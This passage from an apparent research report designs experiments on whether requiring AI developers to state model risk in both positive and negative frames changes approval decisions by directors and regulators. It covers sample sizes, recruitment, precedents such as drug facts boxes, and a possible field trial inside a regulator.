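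Participants in a fifth arm could be told only that the risk is "low". Developers mostly use such words today, so without this arm the experiment would compare the rule with a practice that is still rare.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose 60% of participants approve a model after reading the positive frame and 45% do after reading the negative frame. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each arm is roughly

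n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two approval rates, and 0.15 is the difference between them. A slightly more accurate formula gives 173.

To show that the two-frame format removes the gap, researchers have to compare two gaps: 15 points between the single frames and, if the format works, zero between the two orders. If 52.5% approve in both combined arms, the calculation becomes

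n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.525 × 0.475) / 0.15² ≈ 345.

Each arm needs twice as many people because four approval rates now contribute random error instead of two. There are also twice as many arms, so the total rises from 346 people to 1,380.

Even this study could show only that the gap had shrunk. If approvals were identical in the two combined arms, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. To show that any order effect is too small to matter, researchers need an equivalence test, which Brick and colleagues used for their treatment decisions. For this test, researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore.

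| Question | People per arm | Arms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the frame change approvals by 15 points? | 173 | 2 | 346 |
| Does the two-frame format remove that gap? | 345 | 4 | 1,380 |
| Does it halve the gap? | About 1,370 | 4 | About 5,500 |
| Is the order effect smaller than 10 points? | About 430 | 2 | About 860 |
| Is the order effect smaller than 5 points? | About 1,710 | 2 | About 3,420 |

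The evidence so far suggests that two frames weaken the effect without always removing it, so the third row may be the most realistic.

Using four measures also makes a false positive more likely. If the format had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one would look significant about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95^4). Researchers should therefore name one main measure in advance. Otherwise, they could require stronger evidence on each measure, which would raise the required sample size from 345 to about 490.

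### Finding enough directors and regulators

Each participant could judge several models, but five verdicts from one person give less information than single verdicts from five people, because some directors are cautious about every model. If the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.3, five verdicts give as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3, independent ones. With five verdicts per person, the experiment would need about 610 people instead of 1,380.

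The study would need far fewer people if each person saw all four wordings on different models, because researchers could compare the same director's verdicts across wordings. With eight models per person and the same correlation, about 120 people would be enough. However, a director who has read both frames for one model may start working out the missing figure for the others, which would weaken the effect being studied. Showing each person only one wording is therefore safer. A study with too few people for that could show everyone all four wordings and analyze their first verdicts separately.

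To recruit 1,380 people, researchers would have to invite between about 1,900 and 10,600, judging by the response rates in earlier studies. Toma and Bell invited 1,469 officials, and 13% took part. Of the staff Banuri and colleagues invited, 43% responded at the World Bank, where they were offered a free coffee mug, and 72% responded at DfID, where they were not. Researchers could also recruit through the University of Warwick's *Policymakers Lab*, which brings together public servants and politicians who answer short research surveys.

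Researchers could also recruit from related professions, such as aviation, nuclear and medicines regulation, or from the boards of companies outside AI. This would make the experiment feasible, but these participants can respond differently from the people they stand in for.

A study at the 2015 Paris climate conference gives some reason to worry that tests on students may not show how real decision-makers would respond. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers, more than half of them negotiators, how likely various levels of warming were by 2100. Each policymaker then saw the forecasts of 30 climate models in one of three charts and answered again. Their estimates moved closer to the forecasts when the chart showed every model's result instead of only the average and the range. The choice of chart made no significant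 difference to business students who had spent months preparing to play negotiators.

Bosetti and colleagues conclude that researchers should test displays on the people who will use them. Their student group was smaller, though, so the study might have missed an effect among students. Hart and colleagues also want studies of uncertainty formats to include people who make decisions about managing risk.

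A sensible compromise would be to run a large experiment on people in related professions and a small one on directors and AI regulators, using identical materials in both. With 100 directors, 50 per frame, the margin of error would be about 19 points. That is too wide to measure the effect, but it would still show whether directors respond very differently from the larger group.

Boards decide together, so researchers should test groups too. If each group of five gave one verdict, 1,380 verdicts would take 6,900 people. A smaller study could test whether discussion helps when members have read different frames. Half of each group would read the positive frame and half the negative, and everyone would vote privately before and after talking. The experiment with pairs of development economists could not show this, because both partners had read the same version.

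### What happened with drug facts boxes

The closest precedent for a required format may be the drug facts box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and side effects. Schwartz and Woloshin, who invented the format, review its trials in *The Drug Facts Box* (2013). In one trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with the boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual advertisements. In another trial, described in Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of the people who saw a box correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among those who didn't see one, 9% answered correctly and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

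A two-frame rule is likely to have much smaller effects than these. Drug advertisements seldom say how well a drug works, so the boxes supplied missing facts as well as a clearer layout. When Brick and colleagues kept the facts the same, a similar table improved understanding but did not change decisions. The heartburn question also had a right answer, while the treatment choices in Brick and colleagues' study did not. Schwartz and Woloshin disclosed that they owned shares in a related company, which is another reason to want trials by other researchers.

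Despite good results, drug facts boxes did not quickly become a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirement. Seven of the agency's medical reviewers tried drafting them in 2007, and Congress told the agency in 2010 to consider using them. By 2013, the FDA had said it needed at least another three to five years to decide. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) still recommended that regulators show benefits and harms side by side.

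### A trial inside a regulator

An online experiment can't reproduce the weeks of reading, the meetings with the developer or the consequences of a real decision, but researchers have studied real decisions in other fields. *How Research Affects Policy* found that telling Brazilian mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their cities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. *Impact of effectiveness information format on patient choice of therapy* describes a Danish trial with patients who were making real decisions about treatment. Researchers invited 328 family doctors and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to one of two ways of describing the benefit of statins. They randomized doctors instead of patients, so no doctor had to switch between formats.

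A regulator could give each safety case to two review teams, one reading it in the developer's usual wording and the other in wording like that of the specimen entry. Each team would record a provisional verdict, and a senior official would read both verdicts before making the final decision. Every developer would get the same treatment, which would be fairer than assigning companies to different formats.

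If the two teams' verdicts on the same case had a correlation of 0.5, the regulator would need about 85 cases to detect a 15-point difference in approvals. At 30 cases a year, that would take about three years, and teams would have to use one format throughout. The regulator could also count the flaws each team found and the questions it sent back to the developer, which might show a difference sooner.

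Accidents are too rare to be a practical measure. To detect a fall in the yearly chance of serious failure from 0.1% to 0.05%, researchers would need about 47,000 system-years of data under each format.

A field trial could also show how developers respond to the rule. Real developers have a reason to narrow the definition of failure or put a reassuring heading above the figures. An online experiment would miss this because the researchers write every safety case. If headline risk figures fell soon after the rule began while the models and tests stayed the same, the regulator would know to check how developers had defined failure.
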